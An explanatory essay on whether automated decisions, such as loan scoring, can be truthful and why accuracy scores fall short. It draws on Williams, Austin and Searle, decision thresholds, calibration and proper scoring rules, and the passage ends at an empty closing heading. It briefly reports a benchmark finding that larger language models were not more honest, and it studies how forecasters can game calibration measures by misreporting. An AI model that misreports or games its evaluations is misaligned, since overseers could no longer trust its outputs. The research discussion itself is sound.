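# Can a machine's decision be truthful, and is accuracy enough?

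## What do people mean by a truthful decision, from a person or from a machine?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples, rather than from rules somebody wrote out. Banks use learned systems to judge loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and the language models behind chatbots are learned systems too. Makers and buyers usually judge such a system by its accuracy, the share of its outputs that match answers already on record. People expect more than accuracy from a doctor, a juror or a witness. They also expect truthfulness, which includes how the person found out, whether she said what she thought, and whether the reasons she gave were her real ones. Whether a machine's decision can also be truthful depends partly on how the machine reaches it and partly on what "truthful" means.

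### From a case to an output

Suppose a bank wants to know, before it lends, whether an applicant will default within two years. It has a table of past customers, with one row for each customer and one column for each recorded fact. In supervised learning, a system takes some columns as input and predicts another, designated column (*Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning*, 2024). The input columns are called input variables, written x. Statisticians also call them features, covariates, regressors or explanatory variables (*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, 2022). The target is the quantity to predict, here default within two years. Its recorded value for one customer is that customer's label, y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a loan repaid.

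The system is a function, f(x; θ), in which θ stands for the numbers that training will fit. A toy version needs only two input variables, the number of payments the applicant missed last year (x₁) and her debts as a share of her yearly income (x₂):

f(x; θ) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

Suppose an applicant has one missed payment and debts of 40% of her income. If θ is (0.02, 0.10, 0.20), the output is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.20, an estimated 20% chance of default. If the bank refuses everyone above 15%, it refuses her. If θ is instead (0.02, 0.05, 0.10), the output for the same missed payment and debts is 0.11, and she gets the loan.

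Training determines the system's θ. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a loss function measures how far each output lies from its label, and the training program repeatedly adjusts θ to lower the total loss over all the examples. Suppose the bank's table holds ten past customers with exactly this applicant's missed payment and debts, of whom nine repaid and one defaulted, and the loss is the squared gap between output and label. An output of 0.20 gives a total loss of 9 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 1.00. An output of 0.11 gives about 0.90, so the second θ fits these ten customers better. No θ could bring the total down to zero, because the ten customers have identical inputs but different outcomes. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* stresses that, for such systems in general, we can't expect the inputs to fully determine the outcome.

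The bank then tests the system on customers whose records it kept out of the training. If accuracy is high on the training examples but low on these, the system has overfitted, which means that θ reflects chance features of the old table as well as any real pattern in it.

People use the word "parameter" in two ways, which causes confusion. A manager who says that a decision rests on "a fixed set of parameters" usually means the variables that describe the case, such as income, debts and missed payments. An engineer means θ. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) distinguishes the two in a medical example, where age and pre-existing conditions are the features, death is the target, and the learnable parameters are the numbers inside the network that connect the features to the target. "Input variables" and "fitted numbers" are safer terms. The applicant can dispute her input variables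 because she knows what she owes, but the fitted numbers came from other people's loans.

Real systems have far more of both, but the scheme is the same. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise treats a neural network's output as depending on its input and its adjustable parameters, and describes the aim of training as making the outputs as close as possible to the labels on average. In a language model, the input is the text so far, and there are billions of parameters. In the first stage of training, the label is the next piece of text in a document that somebody had already written.

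### Three things "truthful" can mean

When the applicant complains at the branch, a loan officer tells her that her debts come to 40% of her yearly income. Someone who calls that answer truthful may mean that it is true. They may mean that the officer believes it, and so is being honest even if her file on the applicant is out of date. Or they may be praising the officer as a person who cares about the truth, and see her answer as an example of that.

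Researchers who test language models disagree about the first two meanings. *Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it takes to be true. *AI-LieDar* (2024), a study of language models in simulated social situations, uses "truthfulness" and "honesty" as synonyms for accurately passing on what the model has learned from its surroundings. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines truthfulness as representing information, facts and results accurately, and then discusses honesty under the same heading. The choice of definition can change how a model is rated. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which scores accuracy and honesty separately, found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

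All of these definitions concern outputs, either alone or compared with what the model internally represents as true. They don't cover truthfulness as a character trait, which philosophers have discussed more than engineers have.

### Williams's Accuracy and Sincerity

The best-known recent account comes from the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He took truthfulness to consist of two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity, which he capitalized to mark them as terms of art. Accuracy is the disposition to take care that one's beliefs are true; in his words, "you do the best you can to acquire true beliefs". Sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes. Lowercase accuracy is a percentage that anything producing outputs can have, whereas Williams's Accuracy belongs to an inquirer and shows in how she tries to find out what is true.

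Williams briefly explained why truthfulness involves two virtues in his London Review of Books essay *Why Philosophy Needs History*. Nobody can be everywhere, so the members of any society have to rely on one another's reports of events they did not witness. A report deserves that reliance only if the person giving it looked properly and then passes on what she saw. Skomantas Pocius (2020), in *Truthfulness*, a dissertation on Williams's book, points out that ordinary speech supports this view. Calling a witness's testimony truthful implies both that her statements were correct and that she was not trying to deceive. Pocius adds that truth is a property of judgements and truthfulness a property of persons. Miranda Fricker, in her foreword to the 2025 edition of *Truth and Truthfulness*, speaks of a compound virtue.

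Williams considered Accuracy a virtue, not just a skill, because inquiry meets resistance. Facts are hard to get at, and finding them takes time and money, so an inquirer has to decide how much effort a question deserves. Inquirers also want certain things to be true, or want to stop working. Accuracy includes the habits that hold out against wishful thinking, self-deception and laziness in checking. Williams also separated people from instruments on this basis. He wrote that the people who gather information for a community were always more than reliable or unreliable collectors and transmitters of it, and he gave an artificial satellite as an example of a mere collector and transmitter. A satellite may have a perfect record, but it doesn't have to resist wishes that could lead it astray, because it has none.

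Williams thought the virtue of Accuracy includes the inquirer's methods as well as the state of her will, because people prize Accuracy for being effective. His example of a bad method is Roman augury, in which it was a good sign if chickens ate their grain before a battle. When the chickens refused to eat, one admiral threw them into the sea, and he then lost the battle. The omen turned out to be correct, but augury was still a bad way to predict battles, and a careful augur would have done no better than a careless one.

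So someone can be right without having the virtue, or have it and still be wrong. Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, imagines a man who is convinced, through wishful thinking and bad arithmetic, that he will win the lottery, and who then wins. His belief was true, but there was no virtue in it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the opposite case, in which a villager repeatedly shouts that a bear is coming. He has every reason to think so, but each time it is an enemy in a bear suit. What he says is false, even though he is sincere and has been as careful as anyone could ask.

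McGinn concluded from cases like the lottery winner's that the virtues concern evidence and involve no further duty to truth, since weighing the evidence is all anyone can do. Williams held that evidence cannot be understood without truth, because having evidence for a belief means having reason to think it true. Their dispute matters less here than in the philosophy of truth, because on either view the virtue of Accuracy is different from a high rate of right answers. One hopes Accuracy will lead to a high rate, but luck or easy cases can also produce one.

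A record free of errors doesn't show that someone's decisions are truthful, either. Pocius observes that a person can avoid error by forming no beliefs at all, and that nobody would credit him with Accuracy for it. Similarly, a loan officer can avoid misjudging difficult files by sending them all to head office.

For Williams, Sincerity is trustworthiness in speech, so it too requires more than avoiding lies. A woman tells you that someone has been opening your mail, and you later learn that she did it. Williams defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, made with the intention to deceive the hearer about its content. The woman believed what she said, so she did not lie. But she misled you, because hearers infer more than what a sentence literally says, and by choosing the word "someone" she let you infer that it was somebody else.

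A loan officer can show one virtue without the other. A baker applies for a loan, and his accounts show a bad spring. The officer calls his suppliers, learns that a burst pipe closed the shop for six weeks, compares the takings before and after, and concludes that he will repay. But her branch has already lent all it can for the quarter, so she turns him down and writes that his income is too unstable. She showed great Accuracy in investigating his case but lied to him about the reason for the refusal.

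At the next desk, a colleague is dealing with a man he used to play football with. He skims the file, remembers his friend as a decent man, and tells the manager that the money is safe. He is completely sincere, but he has done nothing to find out whether he is right, and his judgement rests mostly on affection. If the friend repays, the colleague's record will show a correct decision. In a town where nearly everybody repays, he could go on like this for years with a record as good as hers.

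Neither of them is much use to someone who has to rely on what they say. Peter Levine writes in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* that it does little good to be sincere about childish fantasies, or to struggle to understand reality and then keep the results to oneself.

### What this asks of a machine

The bank's learned system has an accuracy score, perhaps a better one than either officer could show, but that score does not settle whether its decisions are truthful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how regulators should respond to false output from language models, argues that accuracy is agreement with a dataset fixed in advance, while truth is a wider notion that, on many accounts, also involves justification and context. That objection concerns only whether the outputs are true, and the other two senses of truthfulness are also hard to apply to the system.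 Saying what one believes requires a belief that could differ from what one says, and it is not obvious that a formula with fitted numbers has one. Williams's remark about satellites suggests that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to have the character of someone who cares about truth. He also held that a team with a shared culture can have the virtues of truth, so we could still look for them in the people who build and run the system.

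Even in the plainest sense, calling a decision truthful assumes that an output like "loan refused" can be true or false. The question is therefore which of these standards a machine's decision can meet, and whether the demand for accurate output fully captures any of them.

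## Can a decision be true or false at all?

When a bank writes "loan refused" to an applicant, it is refusing her a loan, not describing her. A refusal is an act and, like a handshake, is neither true nor false. If a decision is only an act, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine's decision is true, or to criticize it for being false.

The objection draws on the work of the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he pointed out that some sentences look like statements but don't state anything. A woman who smashes a bottle against a ship and says "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" is naming the ship, not reporting that she is naming it. If nobody appointed her to do so, the naming is void, not false. On this view, even a "false promise" is not a misstatement, because a man who promises to repay you with no intention of doing so has still promised,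 though in bad faith.

But Austin later undermined his own contrast between stating and doing. Stating is also an act, and a speaker can lack the standing to perform it. Someone who announces that there are fifty people in the next room without having looked is only guessing. Many other acts must also fit the facts. An umpire changes the game by giving a batsman out, but the crowd can still sensibly argue about whether the batsman was out. Whether a decision can be true therefore depends on what kind of act it is.

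### Findings and rulings

In his last lecture Austin sorted speech acts into five classes, two of which cover most of what people loosely call decisions. A verdictive, or finding, is a judgement about a matter of fact or value, based on evidence or reasons. A jury's verdict is the model, but Austin also listed diagnoses, estimates and grades. An exercitive, or ruling, is the use of a power, as when a judge passes sentence or a minister appoints an ambassador. Austin defined it as "a decision that something is to be so", in contrast to a judgement that it is so. In a damages case, a court makes a finding when it works out what the victim lost and a ruling when it orders somebody to pay.

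People usually call a verdict correct or incorrect rather than true or false, but Austin thought that asking whether it is correct is much the same as asking whether it is true. A five-year prison sentence, by contrast, does not report a fact about the prisoner. It may be harsh, unlawful or unwise, and the judge needs to know the facts before passing it.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle complained that these classes followed no consistent principle, and he based his own partly on what he called direction of fit. He illustrated it with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes around a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper is supposed to make his purchases fit his list, while the detective is supposed to make his list fit the purchases.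 If both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by changing the word, but the shopper can't.

The same test works in a bank. If a clerk records an applicant's debts as 40% of her income when they are 30%, the clerk should correct the record. But if the bank refuses a loan and a cashier pays out the money anyway, the bank has to get the money back, because changing "refused" to "approved" would only cover up the mistake.

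Some official acts have both directions of fit. Institutions need arguments about the facts to end, so they give someone the authority to settle them. Searle observed that if an umpire calls a runner out and the call survives appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, whatever happened on the field. Similarly, a man whom a court wrongly finds guilty is guilty in law, but it still makes sense to ask whether he did it. Searle called such acts representative declarations and noted that, unlike most declarations, such as declaring war, they can be lies. A judge lies, for example, if he finds a man guilty while believing him innocent.

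Automated systems often issue findings of this mixed kind. Suppose a welfare office's program marks a claimant "ineligible" and her payments stop. They stop even if the program misread her file, and in that sense she is ineligible until somebody reverses the finding. An official who tells her she must be ineligible because the system marked her that way is treating the finding's effect as proof that it is true. She can agree that the finding took effect and still use her payslips to show that it was false.

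"Loan refused" is a simpler case, because it doesn't even look like a finding about the applicant when separated from the steps that led to it.

### Taking a loan decision apart

Suppose a learned system handles an application from start to finish. It starts from the findings that the applicant missed one payment last year and that her debts come to 40% of her income. It uses these to compute a forecast, say a probability of 0.30 that she will default within two years. It then compares the forecast with a threshold and issues a ruling.

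The findings are true or false in the ordinary way. The forecast is also supposed to fit the world, although Austin wondered whether a prediction of somebody's behaviour is really a statement, and it is hard to say what would make a probability for one person true. The threshold depends instead on what the bank stands to gain and lose.

Let G be the bank's gain on a loan that the customer repays, and L its loss on a default. If the probability of default is p, lending yields on average

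(1 − p)G − pL

Refusing yields nothing. The bank does better to refuse when pL is larger than (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

p > G/(G + L)

Suppose the forecast is 0.30 and a good loan earns €1,000. At one bank a default costs €4,000, so L = 4G and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. The bank refuses, because lending would lose it €500 on average (0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 4,000). A second bank holds better security and loses only €2,000 on a default, so L = 2G and its threshold is 1/3, about 0.33. It lends, expecting to make €100. The two banks reach opposite decisions on the same applicant with the same forecast, without disagreeing about any fact about her.

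The refusal isn't a prediction that she will default, either. Of ten applicants with a forecast of 0.30, about seven would repay if they got the money. The first bank still has good reason to refuse all ten, since the seven would bring in €7,000 and the other three would cost it €12,000. If each refusal meant "this applicant will default", the bank would be wrong about seven of the ten, but it never made that claim about any of them.

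A threshold also reveals what a bank assumes about its costs. The earlier bank that refused everybody above 15% was acting as though a default cost it between five and six times what a good loan earned. That assumption can be false, and a better forecast won't correct it. If the first bank's defaults really cost €2,000 and not €4,000, it is turning away loans worth €100 each, even though its forecast of 0.30 is accurate. Bontempi (2022), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, studied this mistake with a formula and simulations, starting from an equivalent rule. Misjudging the costs harmed decisions as much as misjudging the probability, and sometimes more. In some settings it led to an expected loss three times higher than the best achievable. Part of the reason is that a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how uncertain an estimate of it can be, while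 the costs have no similar limit.

Even with the right figures for G and L, the bank has chosen to count only its own money, and no figure could confirm that choice. Suppose a public lender also counts the applicant's benefit from a loan she repays, and values it at another €1,000. Each good loan is then worth €2,000, and with defaults still costing €4,000, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.33 (leaving aside what a default would cost her). This lender would approve the application that the first bank refused. We can argue about which policy is better, but neither can be true or false, because neither describes anything.

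An applicant who says "you got it wrong" may therefore mean that her debts are not 40% of her income, that people like her default less often than the system forecasts, that the bank is too cautious, or that it ignored its own rules by refusing her when her forecast was below the threshold. Only the first two are claims that the bank was wrong about her.

### Why a score says anything about a person

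All of this assumes that 0.30 is about the applicant. The system only multiplies and adds numbers, and it isn't obvious how the last one comes to be about a particular woman and her debts.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) opens with a story about this question. Lucie applies for a mortgage online and gives the bank her financial history and access to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank declines, because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what the number means, and the bank tells her that it represents her creditworthiness. When she asks what makes it mean that, the bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, processing her data. She points to one unit in the middle and asks what its output means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

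Cappelen and Dever think that she and the bank are looking in the wrong place. Studying the threads and molecules of a banknote would never explain why it is valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. They argue that meaning also depends largely on relations to things outside, a view philosophers call externalism. In Saul Kripke's version for names, a name's history connects it to a person. A baby's parents name him, other people pick up the name from them, and somebody who has never met him can use it to talk about him, even with mistaken ideas of who he is.

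SmartCredit's programmers trained it on past cases with labels such as "high risk" and "low risk". On the externalist proposal, this training ties the output to the property of being high risk, much as naming a person ties the name to that person. Trained on other examples, the same initial network could have learned to guess people's politics or favourite films.

The proposal leaves some questions about meaning open, as its authors point out. If a programmer mislabels three customers, A, B and C, as high risk when in fact they repaid, the output might mean "high risk" or "high risk, or one of A, B and C". Two standard ways of scoring forecasts in training also penalize confident mistakes differently, so the output could represent slightly different properties depending on which is used. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge.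 The meaning of a score would then depend partly on what its users need it for. Lucie's bank also says it trained SmartCredit on scores given by human assessors, so her 550 might mean only that an assessor would have given her about 550. That could be true even if the assessors were bad judges of risk.

The book's sceptic, Alfred, who builds AI systems, thinks it is loose talk to say that a program tells us anything. When a program that examines photographs of moles prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", he thinks the doctor, not the program, tells the patient that the mole is probably malignant. Asked why the printed words match the doctor's so well, Alfred says that the programmer is speaking through the program. His opponent then imagines a perverse programmer who makes the same program print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" whenever it would have printed the warning about the mole.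 If the programmer supplies all the meaning, the program has become very bad legal software. Alfred protests that its training made it a medical detector, whatever anybody makes it print, which is very close to the externalist's answer.

Alfred also suggests that a score may be useful without meaning anything. A hammer is useful in this way, and so is a pedestrian alarm if drivers swerve when it beeps. A score may likewise only cause bankers to lend or not to lend. His opponent replies that we could describe people in the same way, as obstacles to steer around, but that we gain something by treating what they say as meaningful. Cappelen and Dever admit that they haven't refuted Alfred.

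For Lucie, it matters which version of his scepticism is correct. If only users give scores their meaning, the bank still makes a claim about her when it puts 550 on her file, and that claim can be false. If the score merely prods the bank to act, she can complain that it led to a refusal, but not that it is wrong about her. The bank couldn't ask whether the score was wrong about her either, only whether acting on such scores made money. But banks tell customers that the number represents their creditworthiness, so they can't defend a disputed score by saying it was only a prod.

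The puzzle takes a different form for language models because their outputs are already in English. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever consider whether GPT-3's sentences might get their meaning from the same conventions as ours, or from something quite unlike the human case. Either way, the sentences can be true or false, but that doesn't settle whether the model asserts or believes them.

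### Justified instead of true

The ruling is what changes the applicant's life, and a ruling can't be true, so one might ask only whether the bank can justify it. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) sets out what such a justification would need. The organisation has to state the system's goal and the moral limits on it, and these must be worth accepting. It has to explain how it made them measurable, report how well the system performs, and prove that it applies the same system to everybody. It does all this in public so that people can object and the organisation can revise its choices.

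Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a face recognition system at a stadium gate. Its vendor declares that letting in a terrorist is no worse than turning away a harmless fan, and so trains the system to be right as often as possible. By the reasoning of the loan example, weighting the two errors equally puts the threshold at 50%, so the gate would admit someone with a 40% chance of being a terrorist. Loi and colleagues expect security experts to object, but anyone can do so only if the vendor publishes the weights it gave the two errors.

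Once a system meets these conditions, they argue, every decision that follows from it is justified, even one based on a wrong prediction, such as refusing a loan to somebody willing and able to repay. They borrow the argument from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who held that a person's share of wealth is just if it came about under just institutions that officials ran consistently. We therefore can't judge the share by looking at it alone, and we judge the institutions by their general tendencies. On this view, a model is like an institution. Some errors are unavoidable because the information that would prevent them doesn't exist, costs too much, or is something nobody has the right to collect. Some outcomes also depend on what people will freely choose to do.

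The refused applicant may accept all that and still ask, "why can't you make an exception for me?" Loi and colleagues answer with the example of a hospital that uses a lottery to distribute scarce life-saving treatment. The person in charge recognises the head physician's son and skips the lottery for him. Making an exception for him alone fails to respect everyone else equally. And if everyone who wanted an exception got one, the system would no longer achieve the goal that justified it.

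This is a good answer to the seven applicants out of ten who would have repaid, since that alone doesn't oblige the bank to lend to them. It doesn't answer a woman whose file gives the wrong debts, because she wants the bank to apply the same rule to her real debts, not to make an exception. If the bank refuses to check, it has treated her consistently with everyone else only in the sense that it ran the same program.

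Cases are harder when the record is correct but incomplete. The chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes an automated assessment for state-funded home care. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. Taken literally, the entry may have been true. Austin warned that what a statement leaves out can affect whether we should call it true, and here the omission defeated the purpose of the question. The baker with the burst pipe would have a similar problem if he applied online. The cost of gathering more information is a fair reason not to investigate everybody, but he could send the plumber's bill for free. As the chapter observes, refusing information that people are able and willing to volunteer may fail the cost-benefit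 comparison that is supposed to justify doing without it.

Consistency alone can't justify a decision, as Loi and colleagues agree. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. He may do so with perfect consistency, but he has no good reason to, because the colour of a runner's shoes doesn't affect their speed. A bank's justification also depends on facts. If it publishes a figure for how well its system predicts default, that figure is a finding and may be false. If the bank tested the system on the wrong customers, the justification fails for everyone it refused, however consistently it treated them. Asking for justification therefore keeps the demand for truth but moves much of it from the individual case to claims about the system as a whole.

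A justified ruling can also come with a false explanation. The loan officer whose branch had no more to lend may have been right to turn the baker down, but the reason she gave in her letter was a lie. The refusal itself wasn't, because a refusal doesn't assert anything. An automated letter can just as easily contain a false reason.

Still, the defenders of justification are right that a decision can be good or bad for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* mentions need, desert, and whether people can understand and contest the policy. A college that admitted the applicants with the highest predicted grades would favour those who go on to take easy courses, even if every prediction were correct. The chapter also raises the question of how well a system must predict before anyone may use it, which the justification view leaves open,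 but it gives no threshold. Models that screen reports of child abuse typically score between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where a coin toss gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. They do much better than chance but still flag some families who would never have harmed a child and miss some children who are in danger.

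## What does an accuracy score measure, and what does it leave out?

An accuracy score measures how often a system's outputs match the labels, whether or not those labels are right. It leaves out which way an output was wrong, how sure the system was, and whether it would have been better not to answer. For example, a model that screens reports of child abuse can flag a harmless family or miss a child in danger, and an accuracy score counts each as one error.

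### Two ways to be 90% accurate

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank for a loan, and 100 of them would default. Engineers call a default a "positive" because it is what the system is built to detect. A false positive is an applicant the system flags as a future defaulter but who would have repaid. A false negative is a defaulter the system fails to flag. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces these ideas to early statisticians, who studied how to choose between two probability models based on data.

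If a bank with no model approves all 1,000 applicants and 100 of them default, its accuracy is 90%. A model that flags 120 people, 60 of them correctly, has the same accuracy, because it wrongly flags 60 people and misses 40 defaulters, for a total of 100 errors. The table also includes a more cautious model, which flags 300 people and catches every defaulter. The profits are calculated assuming, as for the first bank, that a good loan earns €1,000 and a default costs €4,000.

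| Policy | Good customers refused | Defaulters given loans | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 100 | 90% | €500,000 |
| Refuse the 120 flagged | 60 | 40 | 90% | €680,000 |
| Refuse the 300 flagged | 200 | 0 | 80% | €700,000 |

The least accurate policy earns the most, because a refused good customer costs this bank only a quarter of what a default does. At the second bank, where a default costs €2,000, refusing the 120 earns €760,000, while either alternative earns €700,000. If a default cost €1,000, refusing the 120 and approving everyone would both earn €800,000, and the cautious model would earn €700,000. Accuracy matches the bank's interests only in that last case, where the two errors cost the same.

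Approving everyone is 90% accurate only because nine in ten applicants repay. In a town where 98% repay, the same policy would be 98% accurate, still without distinguishing one applicant from another. The model that flags 120 people does separate applicants by risk, since half of those it flags would default, compared with about 4.5% of the rest (40 out of 880).

Engineers therefore also report precision, the share of flags that are correct (here 50%), and recall, the share of defaulters the model catches (here 60%). A bank needs both, since it could get perfect recall by flagging everyone, or perfect precision by flagging only one obvious defaulter.

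### Calibration

A flag also discards information. If the bank flags everyone above 0.50, an applicant with a forecast of 0.45 looks the same as one with a forecast of 0.01. Judging the probabilities themselves would be better, but a forecast of 0.45 can't match a label, which is always 0 or 1.

The usual way to check probabilities is to look at many of them together. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which she gives probability p, a share p turn out positive. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups forecasts by their value, finds the gap between that value and the share of positives in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

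People can take a calibrated forecast at face value, but a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose she gives all 1,000 applicants a 0.10 chance of default, which is the base rate, the share of the whole group that defaults. She is perfectly calibrated, although she has not distinguished any applicant from any other. A second forecaster uses the flags and gives 0.50 to the 120 flagged applicants and about 0.045 to everyone else. He is also perfectly calibrated. If the first bank applies its threshold of 0.20 to her forecasts, it lends to everyone and earns €500,000. If it uses his forecasts instead, it refuses the 120 flagged applicants and earns €680,000.

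### Why squared error rewards candour

The Brier score does distinguish the two forecasters. The penalty for each forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of default and y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Lower is better. The base-rate forecaster has an average penalty of 0.09, and her better-informed colleague has one of about 0.068.

The score also gives a forecaster a reason to report what she really thinks. Suppose she believes that the chance of default is q and considers reporting some p, which may be different. She expects the penalty to be (p − 1)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected penalty is

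q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If she believes the chance is 0.30, reporting 0.30 gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.50 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 0 raises it to 0.30. A penalty is called a proper scoring rule if reporting what she believes always gives the lowest expected penalty.

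Absolute error, |p − y|, looks just as reasonable but has a different effect. Her expected penalty becomes

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

If q is below one half, the expected error rises with p, so she does best to report 0. If she believes 0.30, reporting 0.30 gives an average error of 0.42, while reporting 0 gives 0.30. If q is above one half, she should report 1. A bank that paid its forecasters by absolute error would receive almost all zeros, because most applicants are more likely to repay than to default.

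The same thing happens in training. Of the ten identical past customers in the earlier example, one defaulted. Squared error is lowest when the system outputs 0.10 for them, while absolute error is lowest at 0, which does not reflect the one default. Developers train language models with another proper rule, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

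A proper score can also reward finding out more. Suppose a loan officer puts a baker's risk at 0.30 and could phone his suppliers. She thinks the call is equally likely to move her estimate to 0.05 or 0.55. Her expected penalty would then be 0.0475 or 0.2475, an average of about 0.15, compared with 0.21 if she doesn't call. The score resembles Williams's virtue of Accuracy in giving her a reason to investigate. But it does so only when the likely improvement is worth her time, and it gives her just as much reason to copy a well-informed colleague.

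Researchers call a score "truthful" when forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. The term describes incentives, not the forecasts or the forecaster's character. If a loan officer reads default risks in horoscopes and sincerely puts one at 0.90, she expects to score best by reporting 0.90. She will score badly over the years, but the rule is still truthful in this sense. A habitual liar would also report candidly under it if he cared enough about his score.

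The philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew give such penalties a more basic role. In accuracy-first epistemology, the fundamental aim of belief is accuracy, meaning here that a person's degrees of belief are close to the truth, rather than a share of right answers or Williams's virtue. Joyce argued in 1998 that this aim explains why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. If someone is 40% confident that an applicant will default and 40% confident that she will repay, his squared penalties add up to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whichever happens. If he were 50% confident of each, they would add up to 0.50. He can therefore know, without any evidence about the applicant, that other degrees of belief would be closer to the truth. The argument depends on the choice of penalty, because under absolute error both sets of beliefs would score 1. Pettigrew has extended this approach to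 other rules of rational belief.

### When a calibration test rewards misreporting

The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 0.50 chance of heads can't do any better, but she still gets a penalty of 0.25 on every toss. Her score doesn't show whether her forecasts are poor or the events are hard to predict. Calibration measures avoid this problem because their error shrinks towards zero for a calibrated forecaster as cases accumulate. But Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that the existing measures could reward misreporting.

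Their example can be restated with weather that follows a three-day cycle. Rain on the first day is a coin toss, the second day is always dry, and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster who knows this announces a 50%, 0% and 100% chance of rain. After 100 cycles she has announced 50% on 100 days, but it has probably not rained on exactly 50 of them. A total of 45 or 55 would be normal, and the difference from 50 worsens her calibration score.

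Her rival also announces 50% on the first day. If it rains, he announces 50% again on the second day, although he knows it will be dry. If the first day is dry, he announces 0% on the second day and 50% on the third, although he knows it will rain on the third. Either way, he announces 50% twice in each cycle, and it rains on exactly one of those two days. He is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though he misreports a day whose weather he knows for certain. His Brier score is worse than hers, because he receives two penalties of 0.25 in each cycle and she receives only one.

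The problem isn't limited to this contrived weather example. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that under one common measure, smooth calibration error, forecasters have a similar opportunity to gain by misreporting in any long series of independent events whose probabilities stay clear of 0 and 1. They propose computing that error on a random selection of the days, each with an even chance of being included, so that a forecaster who wants to cancel out an earlier imbalance doesn't know which days will count. Under this measure, honest forecasting scores within a constant factor of the best possible score.

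A bank that scores all its applications before learning any outcomes can't use later scores to offset earlier errors. Even so, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) showed in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that a forecaster who knows less could get a better calibration score than one who knows more. Suppose a doctor knows and reports each patient's true risk of a malignant tumour, and these risks are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Her forecasts will almost certainly all be different, so each forms its own group. Each outcome is 0 or 1, at least one third away from her forecast, so her expected calibration error is at least 0.33. A doctor who gives every patient 0.50 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows. Grouping nearby forecasts together doesn't remove the problem. Under all the calibration measures known at the time, replacing every forecast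 with the average forecast could never make the error worse, whatever the outcomes.

Hartline and colleagues then built a measure for such batches under which no misreport has a lower expected error than the truth. The grader chooses a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and sorts the cases into two piles, with forecasts below the cut-off in one pile and all the others in the second. In each pile she adds up the forecasts, subtracts the number of positives that occurred, and squares the difference. She adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of cases, and averages over all possible cut-offs. If q is the true probability for each case, the expected square for one pile is

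(sum of forecasts − sum of q)² + sum of q(1 − q)

The last sum is due to chance. A forecaster can move cases between the two piles by changing her forecasts, but the chance terms still add up to the same total. The other part is zero if she reports the true probabilities, so she can't do better than by doing so.

This removes the reward for hiding what one knows, but it adds very little penalty for knowing nothing. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate is calibrated, so her error on any sound calibration measure must also approach zero as cases accumulate. The bank still needs something like the Brier score to tell her apart from a well-informed colleague.

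Later work has studied the limits of truthful calibration measures. Some measures assess calibration from the perspective of people who use the forecasts to make decisions. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) found that these can reward a forecaster for hedging in advance against uncertain events, as well as for repairing past errors. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that, for forecasts made one after another, no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters.

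In their simplest example, a run of days with a 50% chance of rain is followed by an equal run of days when rain is certain. If each run lasts ten days, the first ten will all be dry about once in a thousand times, and an honest forecaster will look badly calibrated through bad luck. She could repair her record by announcing 50% on the ten days when she knows it will rain. However, the chance of such an opportunity falls exponentially as the runs get longer, and Gokul and colleagues also constructed measures under which the gain from misreporting is almost as small. So for long records, the impossibility of perfect truthfulness matters little in practice.

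### Grading that rewards guessing

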